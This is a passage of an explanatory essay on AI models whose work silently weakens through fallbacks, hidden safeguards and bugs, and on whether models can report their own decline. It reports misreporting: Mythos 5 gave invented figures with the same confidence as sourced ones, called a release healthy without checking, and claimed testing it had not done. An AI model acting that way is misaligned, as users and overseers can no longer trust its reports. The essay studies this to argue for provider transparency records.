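That record helps only if someone has programmed the software to check for it. Suppose a law firm buys a research tool from a company that uses Fable 5 with automatic fallback. The company's software receives Anthropic's notice of the change, but the lawyer sees a normal answer unless the company chose to display that notice. The autopilot on the *Royal Majesty* missed its receiver's warning because nobody had programmed it to check for one. A developer who turns on the fallback should display the notice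 where someone will use the answer.

The share of work affected also depends heavily on the kind of work. Fable 5 fell back in fewer than 5% of sessions overall, but Anthropic reports that it fell back to Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of trials on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 programming tasks. Fable 5 scored 84.3% there, and the unrestricted Mythos 5 scored 88%. If the two did equally well in the trials without a fallback, the fallback lowered the success rate in the other trials by about 18 percentage points. For a programmer whose daily work resembles those tasks, the 20.9% figure is more useful than the average for all customers.

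### Can the model report its own decline?

For many faults, a model can't report that its work has become worse, because nothing in its input indicates the change. The input doesn't show which server is running the model or how much effort the default setting allows, unless the surrounding software includes that information. After the caching bug deleted Claude's earlier reasoning, the conversation was shorter, with no marker where the missing part had been. The instruction to write less was visible in the input, but the model had no way to compare its work with and without that instruction.

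A model can report its confidence in an answer, but the evidence from 2026 on how reliable such reports are is mixed. In chemistry tests of Mythos 5, experts found that it gave figures with the same confidence whether it had taken them from a source, estimated them from neighbouring values or made them up. The experts could tell the difference only by working the figures out again. The system card's list of shortcomings from the company's own use of the model includes one case where it reported a software release as healthy without checking enough, and another where it reported testing a piece of work from end to end when it had not. If a model states the same confidence for sourced and invented figures, that confidence will not drop when a fault makes it invent figures more often.

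Reduced effort doesn't always come with false assurance. Mythos 5 wrote 240 proofs for the problems of the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, and only one was marked down by more than one judge. In that attempt, which ran at the lowest effort setting, the model proved a special case and did not claim a full solution. Mathematics is a favourable case, however, because a reader can find a gap in a proof on the page but can't detect an invented boiling point that way. Later models may also be getting better at this. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model is less likely than its predecessors to claim falsely that it has completed a task.

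The hidden safeguard on Fable 5 would have made a good test of self-knowledge, since engineers knew exactly when they had weakened the model. Anthropic looked for something related, signs of apparent distress in the model's output and internal activity. These signs increased with early prototypes of the safeguard, which made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly. The launched version produced no more of them than the unrestricted model did. The measurements were not designed to show whether the model could detect its own weakness, so they don't settle the question, but they give no reason to expect a smoothly weakened model to signal its decline. When interviewers asked Mythos 5 about its internal states, its responses repeatedly included requests to check them against other evidence. The same check makes sense for its answers about its own performance.

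### Rules against passing off weaker work

Both companies publish guidelines for model behavior that apply when a model does weaker work without saying so. Claude's constitution, which Anthropic published in January 2026, allows the model to decline all or part of a task without giving its reasons, but not to hide that it is declining. It treats delivering a watered-down result while pretending otherwise as a form of dishonesty. OpenAI's Model Spec instructs its models by default not to mislead users, and counts deliberately withholding information that would materially change a user's understanding as a kind of lying.

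These rules apply to what the model does. In June 2026 the company weakened the model from outside. If it did so with steering vectors or fine-tuning, the model could have followed its constitution fully and tried its best, and the user would still have received a watered-down result that looked like full effort. Altering the prompt conflicts more directly with the constitution, because an added instruction to hold back without saying so would require the model to do what the constitution forbids.

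A provider could close the gap by holding its own systems to the standard it sets for the model. Each answer could include a short record of the model that wrote it, the effort setting, any part of the conversation the software removed, and any safeguard that changed the result. The serving software already has most of these facts, so the record would not depend on the model's knowledge of itself. It would have exposed the lower default and the hidden restriction immediately. It would also have shown a user affected by the caching bug that her session was losing its earlier reasoning at every turn, while the engineers still believed this happened only once.
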